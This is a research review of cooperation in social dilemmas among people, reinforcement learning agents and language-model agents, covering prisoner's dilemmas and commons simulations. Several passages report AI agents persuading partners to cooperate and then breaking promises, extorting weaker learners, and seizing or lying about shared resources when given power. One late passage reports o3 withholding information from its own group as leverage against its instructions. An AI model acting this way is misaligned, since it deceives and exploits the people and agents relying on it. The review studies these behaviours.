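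The conversations were non-binding, but they addressed the doubt that keeps people from cooperating when they would benefit from it. Players were also mostly truthful. Those who promised to cooperate as long as their partner did kept their word at least 94% of the time, though they carried out threats to punish only about half the time.

When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, although by the last three matches the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Their play most often resembled tit for tat with people and unconditional cooperation with the AI. Anwar and Georgalos warn that these strategy estimates are weak, because the two strategies look identical until someone defects, and fewer than one round in six with the AI came after a defection. People showed little sign of replacing trust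 with explicit rules. When they could chat before every round, only about 3% of their messages stated a rule for the rest of the match, whether their partner was a person or the AI.

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in China each play ten rounds, with a new, anonymous partner every round. Players exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate, but they could not reward or punish a partner later, so defection always earned more. The AI partners were GPT-4 agents with one of three personas. A cooperative agent tried to help its partner, a selfish one pursued its own points, and a fair one balanced its own interest with the joint interest while slightly favoring its own.

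All three kinds of agent often persuaded people to agree to cooperate. The selfish agents then often broke the agreement, the fair ones occasionally did, and the cooperative ones kept it. Among students who knew whether their partner was a machine, only the fair agents received as much cooperation as human partners did. Students cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, and broke more promises to them than to the fair ones.

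An agent that always kept its promises therefore did worse than one that sometimes broke them. The fair agents received more cooperation, and whenever they defected, they earned more in that round than they would have by cooperating. Occasional betrayal may not be what led the students to cooperate, since the personas also differed in how they wrote and reasoned. Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlations, and suggest that the fair agents came closest to the human habit of cooperating but being ready to stop if others don't cooperate.

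GPT-5.2 was nearly as accommodating in the other experiment, yet people who could talk to it rarely exploited it. One likely reason is that it could retaliate in the next round. But the two studies also used different models, payoffs and participants, so comparing them can't show that this was the cause.

### What people bring to the games

People come to laboratory games with moral habits that the payoffs did not create. When no equilibrium supported mutual cooperation, 34% of people in the data that Dal Bó and Fréchette collected still opened their first match by cooperating, and 17% did so in their fifteenth. About half of eBay's buyers rated their sellers, although a purely selfish buyer would leave that work to others. A group with such habits already contains the cooperative partners who make cooperation worthwhile. Language models may inherit some of these habits from human writing,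 as Byrnes argues, but an agent that learns only from reward would have to acquire them during training.

People also can't copy themselves. Swanson ran eight accounts by hand and had to give each new one its own email address and listing style, whereas a program could run thousands. Copying could also help customers, but only if they knew which sellers were copies. If they caught one dishonest copy, they would then know what to expect from the rest.

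Finally, as in most of the evolutionary models, both players in these prisoner's dilemmas had the same payoffs and neither could change the rules. The students in Wang and colleagues' experiment came closest to having power without consequences, because they never met the same agent twice. They treated the agents that kept every promise worse than they treated each other.

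## Reinforcement learning agents in social dilemmas

Unlike a person, an agent that starts from random behavior learns only from its reward, so it gives a cleaner test of whether learning leads to cooperation when cooperating earns more reward. Agents that each maximize their own reward usually settle into defection, even in games long enough to sustain cooperation. Most known remedies change the reward, the learning rule or the mix of partners.

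### Why independent learners defect

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 point a round and mutual defection −2. The discount factor was 0.96, far above the minimum needed to sustain cooperation. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Such a policy could express tit for tat or grim trigger, yet pairs of ordinary learners ended up averaging −1.98 points a round.

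These agents were independent learners, which means each treated its partner as a fixed part of the environment. An independent learner's algorithm estimates how a small change to the agent's own policy would affect its reward if the partner's policy stayed the same, then makes the change that raises reward.

With the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), cooperating in a single round loses the agent 1 point if the partner defects and 2 if the partner cooperates. The agent can recover this loss only if cooperating makes the partner more likely to cooperate in the next round. Let r be the increase in that probability. The partner's cooperation in the next round is worth up to 4 points, because an agent that defects gets 5 if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects. At δ = 0.9, cooperating with a defecting partner is worthwhile only if 0.9 × 4r is more than 1, so r must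 be above 0.28. With a cooperating partner, r must be above 0.56. Early in training, the partner's responses are random and r is close to zero on average, so both agents learn to defect.

Once both agents defect, exploration rarely gets them out. If each tries the other move 5% of the time, an agent that experiments with cooperation faces defection 19 times out of 20 and averages 0.15 points, compared with 1.2 for defecting. Both cooperate in only one round in 400, so they get almost no data on what to do after mutual cooperation and haven't learned to continue it. To escape, both would have to change their policies in matching ways at about the same time, but each algorithm controls only its own agent's policy.

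### When cooperation takes many steps

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied games in which agents must learn whole policies to cooperate or defect, rather than choose a single move as in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points directly, but the shooter has the apples to itself while the rival is gone. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or rivals were removed for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful. In the Wolfpack game, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close by when one catches it. The wolves hunted together more when this bonus was larger.

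Giving the agents larger neural networks made them more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute both effects to the larger networks being better at learning the harder behavior in each game. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, coordinating a hunt is harder than chasing prey alone.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily in both games. In the theory of repeated games, patience instead supports cooperation, because patient players give more weight to future punishment for defecting. In Gathering, aggression also brings future rewards, since an agent benefits from the time it spends shooting only after its rival is gone. The tournaments of fixed strategies didn't allow players to remove a rival.

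### Changing the reward

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used two games for groups of five. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and an area agents strip bare never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Agents in both games could fine each other, which took 1 point from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from its target.

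Selfish agents did badly in both games even though they could impose fines. An agent that fines an overharvester gives up some of its own reward to do so but shares the benefit with everyone else, so being able to impose fines doesn't give any agent a reason to do it.

Hughes and colleagues gave agents such a reason by changing the reward. Following an economic model of fairness, they subtracted one penalty for having less than others, which they compare to envy, and another for having more, which they compare to guilt. In the version for a single round with N players, the agent's reward is

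own points − [α/(N − 1)] × (total amount by which others are ahead) − [β/(N − 1)] × (total amount by which the agent is ahead).

The numbers α and β set the strength of envy and guilt. Suppose one of five agents has 10 apples and the others have 2 each. If an agent with 2 apples has α = 5 and β = 0, its envy penalty is 5/4 × 8 = 10, which makes its reward −8. If it fines the leader, it drops to 1 point and the leader drops to −40. It is then behind only the other three agents, by 1 point each, so its penalty falls to 3.75 and its reward rises to −2.75. The fine therefore raises this agent's reward by 5.25, though it would lower a selfish agent's reward by 1.

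In Harvest, one envious agent among five could keep the apples from running out by fining those who took too many, although the group lost much to fines. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because fining an agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive to it. Guilt did help, since the quickest way for an agent to stop being ahead was to clean and let apples grow for the others. In groups of five agents with guilt, two ended up doing most of the cleaning. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared, which suggests that the penalties work partly by giving an immediate signal about harm that would otherwise appear much later.

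Some of these agents cooperated even when their partner could not return the favor or punish them. In another game, one agent held all the apples and could press a button that sent the uneaten ones to such a partner. Agents with guilt pressed it significantly more often than selfish agents. This is intrinsic cooperation, but the programmers wrote the guilt into the agents' reward. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether a population of learning agents could evolve such a preference. They also found that agents with guilt were easy to exploit, so guilt worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it.

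A simpler change is to give every agent the team's total reward, which makes cooperation the better choice even against a partner who always defects. The agent then never has a reason to retaliate, so an outsider with selfish goals can exploit it. Team reward also makes learning harder. An agent that does nothing useful still receives credit for the apples its teammate picks, so some agents learn to be lazy. Hughes and colleagues note that misleading credit becomes a bigger problem as the group grows.

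Information about reputation also has to come from outside the agent. Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark shows each player its partner's past interactions and those of the partner's earlier partners. But an agent learns to protect its record only if some of the partners it meets already treat agents with bad records worse than those with good ones.

### Anticipating the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues kept the reward selfish and changed the learning rule. Their method, LOLA, takes into account that the partner is learning too. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policies and V₁ is agent 1's expected reward, an independent learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise

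V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇V₁,

where Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step and ∇V₁ shows how agent 1's reward changes with the partner's policy. The partner learns from how agent 1 treats it, so Δθ₂ depends on θ₁. Agent 1 can therefore choose a policy that makes the partner's next step a helpful one. Retaliating against defection does this, because the partner then earns more by cooperating and learns to do so.

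Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit for tat in 81% of cases. The table shows what an agent earned per round with each learning rule.

| | Partner is an independent learner | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent learner earns** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent earns** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent gains by adopting LOLA whichever learning rule its partner uses. Foerster and colleagues tested a more elaborate agent that anticipates a LOLA partner's learning. Against LOLA, it earned −1.17, slightly less than another LOLA agent earned. So in this game a self-interested developer would choose LOLA, which leads to cooperation.

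In its basic form, however, LOLA requires the exact parameters of the partner's policy, which rivals seldom share. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with and without these parameters in the Coin Game, where picking up any coin earns 1 point but taking a coin of the partner's color makes the partner lose 2. LOLA agents that had the parameters picked their own color about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the partner's policy from its behavior. Independent learners took coins regardless of color.

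LOLA also assumes that the partner is an independent learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behavior as "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can steer the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) likewise attributes LOLA's failures to agents that try to enforce compliance and count on the partner to respond.

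Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained agents without access to their partner's parameters. Each agent's memory covers a long series of games, during which the partner updates its policy several times. Maximizing total reward over the series lets an agent learn that its actions in early games change how the partner plays in later ones.

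Against independent learners, these learning-aware agents turned to the kind of extortion Press and Dyson described. They led their partners to cooperate in the early games and exploited them toward the end. Two players with fixed extortionate strategies stay at mutual defection, but when two of these agents met while still learning, each rewarded the other for cooperating more, so both learned to cooperate.

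The learning-aware agents cooperated with each other only when they also trained with independent learners. In groups without independent learners, they never stopped defecting against each other. Meulemans and colleagues explain that in such groups the agents no longer see anyone learn, so they can't learn from experience that a policy like tit for tat can change a partner's behavior.

The same pattern appeared in a two-player version of Cleanup. When paired with each other, learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more fairly and attacked each other less, but they got independent learners to do more than their share. The independent learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by rival methods. In both games, self-interest led agents to cooperate with partners who could influence them and to exploit those who could not.

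### Learning who the partner is

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents learned to cooperate with each other without a special learning rule. They did so under both a standard algorithm and a new one that the researchers designed. The agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds and could see the full history of the current game. Each agent played half of its training games against another learner and half against fixed strategies with a one-round memory, each defined by five randomly drawn probabilities. The agents didn't know which kind of partner they faced.

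To find out why, the researchers trained agents in stages:

1. An agent that met only random fixed strategies learned to recognize each one during the game and switch to the best reply.
2. A new agent that trained only against this adaptable agent learned to extort it.
3. Two extortioners from stage 2, trained against each other, moved to cooperation.

When the learners played only each other, they ended up in mutual defection. The same happened when the researchers kept the mix of opponents but told each agent at the start whom it was facing. An agent that knows this doesn't need to test its partner and adapt during the game, and if it doesn't adapt, its partner can't influence it.

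Of these results, this one comes closest to cooperation from self-interest alone, because neither the reward nor the standard algorithm favors cooperation. The agent learns to cooperate because it trains with a mix of partners. Many random strategies treat a cooperator differently from a defector, so an agent that trains with them has reason to pay attention to how its partner responds. An agent that trains only with copies of itself would not get this experience.

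Two features of the experiment limit how far the result extends. First, the number of rounds was fixed. Weis and colleagues say this approximates an endless game well enough for the small networks they used, but a more capable learner might discover that defecting in round 100 is safe. Second, the agent in stage 2 exploited a partner that adapted to it and couldn't push back. People who adjust to an AI system's behavior without being able to change its training could be in the same position.

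### A proof for agents that play themselves

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves mathematically that simple learners can move from defection to cooperation. The learners use Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. After each move, the agent adjusts its estimate for that action slightly toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the next situation. Here, the situation is what both players did in the previous round, and the players are copies that share one table of estimates.

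The result requires win-stay, lose-shift to be sustainable, which it is if the discount factor exceeds (T − R)/(R − P). With the usual payoffs this ratio is 1, so the proof doesn't apply. With T lowered to 4, the ratio is 0.5. Suppose the discount factor is 0.6 and the agents start out preferring to defect in every situation. After mutual defection, their estimates are 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating. After mutual cooperation, their estimates are 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating. Without exploration, learning then goes as follows.

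1. Both agents defect and earn 1 point a round. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 5 toward its true value of 2.5. When it drops below 4, both switch to cooperating in that situation.
2. They now cooperate once, return to defecting in the next round, cooperate again, and so on. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 7 toward 4.4. When it drops below 6, both switch to cooperating there too.
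3. Both now cooperate in every round. The estimate for this rises toward 7.5, so they have no reason to change again.

The agents still defect after a round in which only one of them cooperated, so they have learned win-stay, lose-shift.

The starting estimates have to be optimistic. If the agents had initially valued cooperation after mutual defection at less than 2.5, they would have defected forever. If they had valued it after mutual cooperation at less than 4.4, they would have kept alternating. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to agents that explore rarely and learn in small steps, showing that with high probability they reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating pattern. In simulations, agents that explored 20% of the time never learned to cooperate.

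Self-play also removes the main obstacle for independent learners, which is that two agents exploring separately almost never switch to cooperation together. In self-play, both agents use the same table, so when one switches to cooperation, the other does too in the same round. Neither learns that cooperating alone is a losing move, except through rare exploration.

Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate Q-learners also cooperated most of the time, so independent learning doesn't always end in defection. The outcome depends on the payoffs, the starting estimates and the amount of exploration. Cooperation isn't always desirable. Bertrand and colleagues refer to collusion in their title because similar algorithms set prices for competing firms, whose customers lose if the firms stop competing.

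### Training language models in social dilemmas

Language models start training in these games with habits learned from human writing and earlier training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether these habits survive ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained several open models on three repeated games, with each model maximizing its own reward. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with the moves relabeled A and B so that the models couldn't simply recall what they had read about it.

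In the other two games, players divide items that they value differently. Each player submits a claim, and if the claims add up to more than the number of items available, the players share the items in proportion to their claims. Suppose ten hats are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. If both claim all ten, each gets five and together they earn 55 points. If the player who values them less claims none, the total is 100. The values change from round to round, so both players would earn more over time by letting whoever values the items more have them. In any single round, though, a player earns more by claiming everything. One of the two games lets each player send a message before making a claim.

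In all three games, the models' average rewards fell to the level that greedy play produces. Letting the models talk didn't prevent this, although a single conversation had greatly increased cooperation between people and GPT-5.2. The greedy models could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI that cooperated too much when set to think only briefly. The models became ruthless without being asked to, because each had learned to maximize its own reward while the others did the same.

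A cooperative model may be easy to exploit because its cooperation is a fixed habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues had five models play a game in which a group must contribute enough money to avert a possible disaster. Four of the five contributed even when the chance of disaster was zero, so giving could not benefit them. Huynh and colleagues conclude that cooperation among copies of a model is not evidence that the model adapts to incentives or to its partners.

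Piche and colleagues got better results from Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. Reinforcement learning usually strengthens an action in proportion to its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the agent's average in that situation. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage, A₁, with

A₁ + c × A₂ × H₁,

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, H₁ is a sum of the agent's own past advantages that counts recent ones more, and c is a positive constant. If things have been going well for the agent, H₁ is positive and training strengthens actions that help the partner. If things have been going badly, H₁ is negative and training strengthens actions that hurt the partner.

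The resulting models cooperated with each other and punished greedy partners. A greedy learner trained against a fixed copy of one of these models failed to exploit it and learned to cooperate. The models still pursue their own reward, but their reciprocity comes from the update rule. Training requires every agent's rewards, which competing companies would have to agree to share, but the finished model needs only its own observations.

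Ordinary training can reduce cooperation even when it doesn't involve social dilemmas. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open models at three stages: before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with the last 40 rounds visible, base models cooperated about 54% of the time, fine-tuned models 13–16% and fully trained models 9–12%.

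The base models may not have been cooperating in any meaningful sense, since their cooperation rate in this game was close to 50% and hardly changed when cooperation became less rewarding. The effect of memory is more informative. Memory is one of the conditions under which agents are supposed to learn cooperation, but across six games, letting agents see 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 in fine-tuned models and 11 in models that had completed ordinary training. Most of the increase in this effect was already present after fine-tuning on demonstrations, so imitation seems to account for more of it than reward does.

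## Language-model agents sharing a common resource

Many shared resources, like the apples in Harvest, renew themselves only if their users leave enough behind. Since 2024 researchers have put groups of language models in such dilemmas. The groups often fail because the models either won't limit their use or can't work out how much to limit it.

### A lake with five fishermen

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish in the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation then reveals all five catches, the agents discuss them in a group chat, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months. The prompt gives each agent the goal of maximizing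 its own income over many months and contains no instruction to cooperate.

If each agent catches 10 tons from a full lake, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the agents can do the same every month. If each catches 12 tons instead, 40 tons remain and grow to 80, which lowers the sustainable share to 8 tons each. If the agents keep catching 12, only 20 tons remain after the second month. These grow to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month. Each has then caught 32 tons in total, compared with the 120 it could have caught in a year at 10 tons a month.

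A single agent faces a larger temptation. If one catches 30 tons while the others catch 10 each, it immediately gains an extra 20 tons. The lake then recovers to only 60 tons, which cuts everyone's sustainable share from 10 tons to 6.

Piatti and colleagues ran the simulation five times with each model for each of three stories: fishermen on a lake, shepherds on a pasture and factories on a river. Only five of the 16 models ever made the resource last 12 months. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in 8 of its 15 runs. Most of the others exhausted the resource in the first month. The arithmetic was the same in all three stories, but GPT-4-turbo succeeded in every fishing run and in no pasture run.

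Conversation helped the agents conserve the shared resource. When Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat, the four best models overused the resource by 22%. More than half of the messages were attempts to negotiate, usually over a limit on each agent's catch, while excuses and punishment together made up about 1%.

A hint helped weaker models even more. Each agent read that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. The hint drew on how people make moral judgments by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Average survival rose by four months, and Claude 3 Haiku went from surviving one month to twelve in the fishing version. Piatti and colleagues think the models had overfished because they failed to foresee the long-term effects of greed.

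But the sentence also stated the sustainable amount, so the agents no longer had to calculate it. The improvement may have come more from the number than from the moral principle. In a separate test, Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a catch without any group discussion. No model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and accuracy on this test accounted for 92% of the differences in survival time between models. Incompetence therefore probably explains much of the failure in 2024.

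### What survival of the stock can show

A selfish agent with the lake to itself would also conserve it, because it could catch 50 tons every month, or 600 in a year, but only 100 if it emptied the lake in the first month. Piatti and colleagues also note that even a purely selfish agent has to weigh today's catch against future ones. In a group, a selfish agent may hold back because overfishing would provoke the others to overfish too. A healthy lake could therefore result from intrinsic cooperation, instrumental cooperation, or agents simply accepting whatever number someone proposes in the chat.

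In one experiment, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. With the newcomer, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and cut back after the others talked to it. Social pressure can therefore restrain a selfish agent, as those who argue that cooperation pays would expect, but the resource still collapsed in most runs.

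### Later runs of the simulation

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again lasted 12 months in every run, as did the newer DeepSeek-V3. The smaller models emptied the lake within two months. GPT-4o-mini lasted one month without the hint and 12 with it.

Cooperative partners could partly replace the hint. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month, then accepted the limit the others proposed, and the fish stock survived in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock survived in one run of three. With three, it collapsed in the first month, before discussion could help.

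Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the story, in which the agents shared a house and had to spend effort removing trash before it made the house unlivable. They describe this task as mathematically equivalent to the fishing version. Eight of 11 models lasted 12 months in every run, including five that had always failed at fishing. The agents sometimes proposed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. Curvo and colleagues suggest that models, like people, may try harder to avoid losses than to make gains, or that they picked up human habits about sharing chores from their training data. Either way, the models were responding to the story as well as the payoffs.

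In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with GPT-4.1 and three other models and gave the agents brief descriptions of how they regarded each other. Groups with friendly or trusting relations generally sustained the resource better than groups with hostile ones, but friendly descriptions weren't reliably better than no description.

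*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let the agents write and vote on their own rules, with penalties for large catches and the power to remove a member. When fish were abundant, self-government raised by 22.5 percentage points the share of groups in which all five agents survived. When the lake could not feed everyone, the advantage disappeared. The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted them down.

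### Reasoning models and public goods

A selfish agent can gain by conserving a shared stock, but not by contributing to a public good in a single round. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave each of four players 100 points to keep or contribute. The game doubled the contributions and split them equally, so a contributor got back only 50 of its own 100 points. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

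| Developer and models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

These pairs of models may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also changed the reasoning of a single model. When they made GPT-4o write out 15 steps before choosing, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer cut the rate by more than half.

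In a single round, the reasoning models were right about their own payoffs. In a repeated game, if the others will stop contributing for good once someone fails to contribute, contributing is a best reply whenever the chance of another round is at least one third. Li and Shirado had groups play ten rounds without telling them how many there would be. Groups of four o1 agents contributed about 20% of the time throughout and earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o agents.

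In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less. As the game went on, GPT-4o agents contributed less and o1 agents somewhat more. In evenly mixed groups, cooperation settled below 50%. The o1 agents earned more than their partners but less than agents in cooperative groups, as extortionate strategies do in the prisoner's dilemma.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added the option of punishment. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them among its members. Punishing took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

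Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people had contributed in an earlier experiment with this design. The other three models without explicit reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. The reasoning models contributed less, from 5.4 tokens for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. In o1-mini's groups, 69% of contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. People had punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model mostly rewarded.

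Contributions by o3-mini rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest to 11.1 and then 12.6, though the last figure comes from a single run. The results therefore don't establish that more thinking always means less cooperation. The game also shuffled the agents' labels every round and allowed no messages, so an agent could neither build a reputation nor recognize a partner who had treated it well. This may partly explain why the reasoning models free-rode.

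The same model's level of cooperation also varies from game to game. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23% of Li and Shirado's single-round games, but it contributed an average of 14.3 out of 20 tokens in the game with sanctions and kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing in every run by Curvo and colleagues.

### When one agent can take what is left

The agents in these games had equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests what happens when one agent has more power than the others, using a game adapted from a laboratory experiment with people. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, without communicating. Each can take up to $30 a round. The remainder then doubles, up to $120, but if it is below $12, the pool is lost. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves.

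In one variant, a "boss" moves after the other three, under the same $30 limit. In another, a "king" moves last and may take everything left. In the harshest variant, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it. The table gives the percentage of runs, out of five, in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
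| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results under equal power look much better than those from GovSim, but the game is also easier. An agent that takes $3 more earns $1 but loses $0.75 from its own share of the remainder, so greed gains it only $0.25. Even GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake in a month, kept this pool from running out. The higher survival rates therefore don't show that newer models are better at restraint.

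The kings' behavior is harder to excuse, because seizing everything early is a mistake even for a selfish king, as long as his subjects hold back. Suppose the three subjects take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king also takes $15, he earns $20 and the pool refills, so he can earn $240 over 12 rounds. A king who takes all $75 earns $25 and destroys the pool. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what remained, and the pool collapsed in the first round.

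Borah tested whether the models understood this. All six models answered correctly at least 92% of the time when asked to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable plan that would earn more over several rounds. Most did not act on that knowledge when they held the king's power.

GPT-4o and o3 did best as kings. In the surviving runs that Borah plots, they took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last. The agents knew how many rounds remained, and a selfish king with that knowledge would do the same, because in the last round he has no future income to protect. Their restraint therefore looks at least partly instrumental, although for 11 rounds it was indistinguishable from concern for their subjects.

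### Contributions that ignore the stakes

The opposite failure is to cooperate when it helps nobody. In the disaster game of Huynh and colleagues, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, or 20 per player, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. The models mostly contributed even when p was zero.

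A player in a group that pays nothing expects to keep 36 units at p = 0.1 but only 4 at p = 0.9, while a player in a group that splits the target keeps 20 in both cases. A group therefore does best by paying nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 units when it is above. Four of the five models paid about 20 units each at both ends of the range. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half their games at p = 0.9 and never at p = 0.1.

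When asked separately which plan paid better, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually chose correctly at each risk level, yet they kept paying the same amount at all of them. When Huynh and colleagues told the agents that only their own final cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's payments at zero risk dropped from 18 units to 0.3, but it still paid 20 at a risk of 10%. With this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted its payments to the size of the risk, paying about 8 units at 10% and 20 at 90%.

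The models adjusted somewhat to their partners, but rarely in the most profitable way. Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five programs that followed fixed rules. The models made the most profitable choices in 186 of 1,000 such games, and in all 186 the best choice was simply to pay an equal share. Qwen3-235B kept paying even after its partners had refused to pay so often that the target could no longer be reached.

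Groups whose members contribute a fixed amount can also fail when one member is replaced. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed exactly 2 units in nearly every round, and groups of six copies always reached the target. Qwen3-235B usually did the same for nine rounds and contributed nothing in the tenth. When it replaced one of the six Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups that contributed more than the target required could still reach it with such a partner.

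Huynh and colleagues then simulated competition between the models, with agents copying those that earned more. The agent that contributes least to its group ends up with the most, whether or not the group reaches the target. In a population of six, which forms a single group, competition therefore favored Qwen3-235B. At p = 0.9, the resulting groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of 30 with random groups, competition favored Gemini at moderate and high risk. Generous strategies in the prisoner's dilemma also did better in large populations, where earning more than one's immediate partners matters less.

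### Unwilling or unable

A failed group may contain agents that refuse to help, agents that don't know how to, or both. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed an experiment to tell these apart. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. A public directory lists who holds what. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece and keeps its own copy. Every agent has instructions to maximize the revenue of the whole group. No agent gains directly by refusing, so this is not a social dilemma.

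A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits finished tasks immediately completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17% of the program's total, and the weaker o3-mini completed 103, or 50%. Across eight models, general ability didn't predict how many tasks a model completed.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. If the system sends all the requests, any remaining shortfall should come from agents that don't answer. If it answers all the requests, the shortfall should come from agents that fail to ask or to submit. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total.

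| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

By this measure, o3 could do the work but withheld information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to help but made requests poorly. The result for o3-mini is puzzling because it answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated, yet its score fell to 17% when the system made requests automatically. Automatic requests may therefore change how a model behaves as well as reveal how willing it is to help.

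o3's written reasoning strengthens the case against it. Yadav and colleagues found explicit talk of withholding or leverage in 39% of its private notes, but in none of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". It often planned to get what it needed first and to share only on certain conditions.

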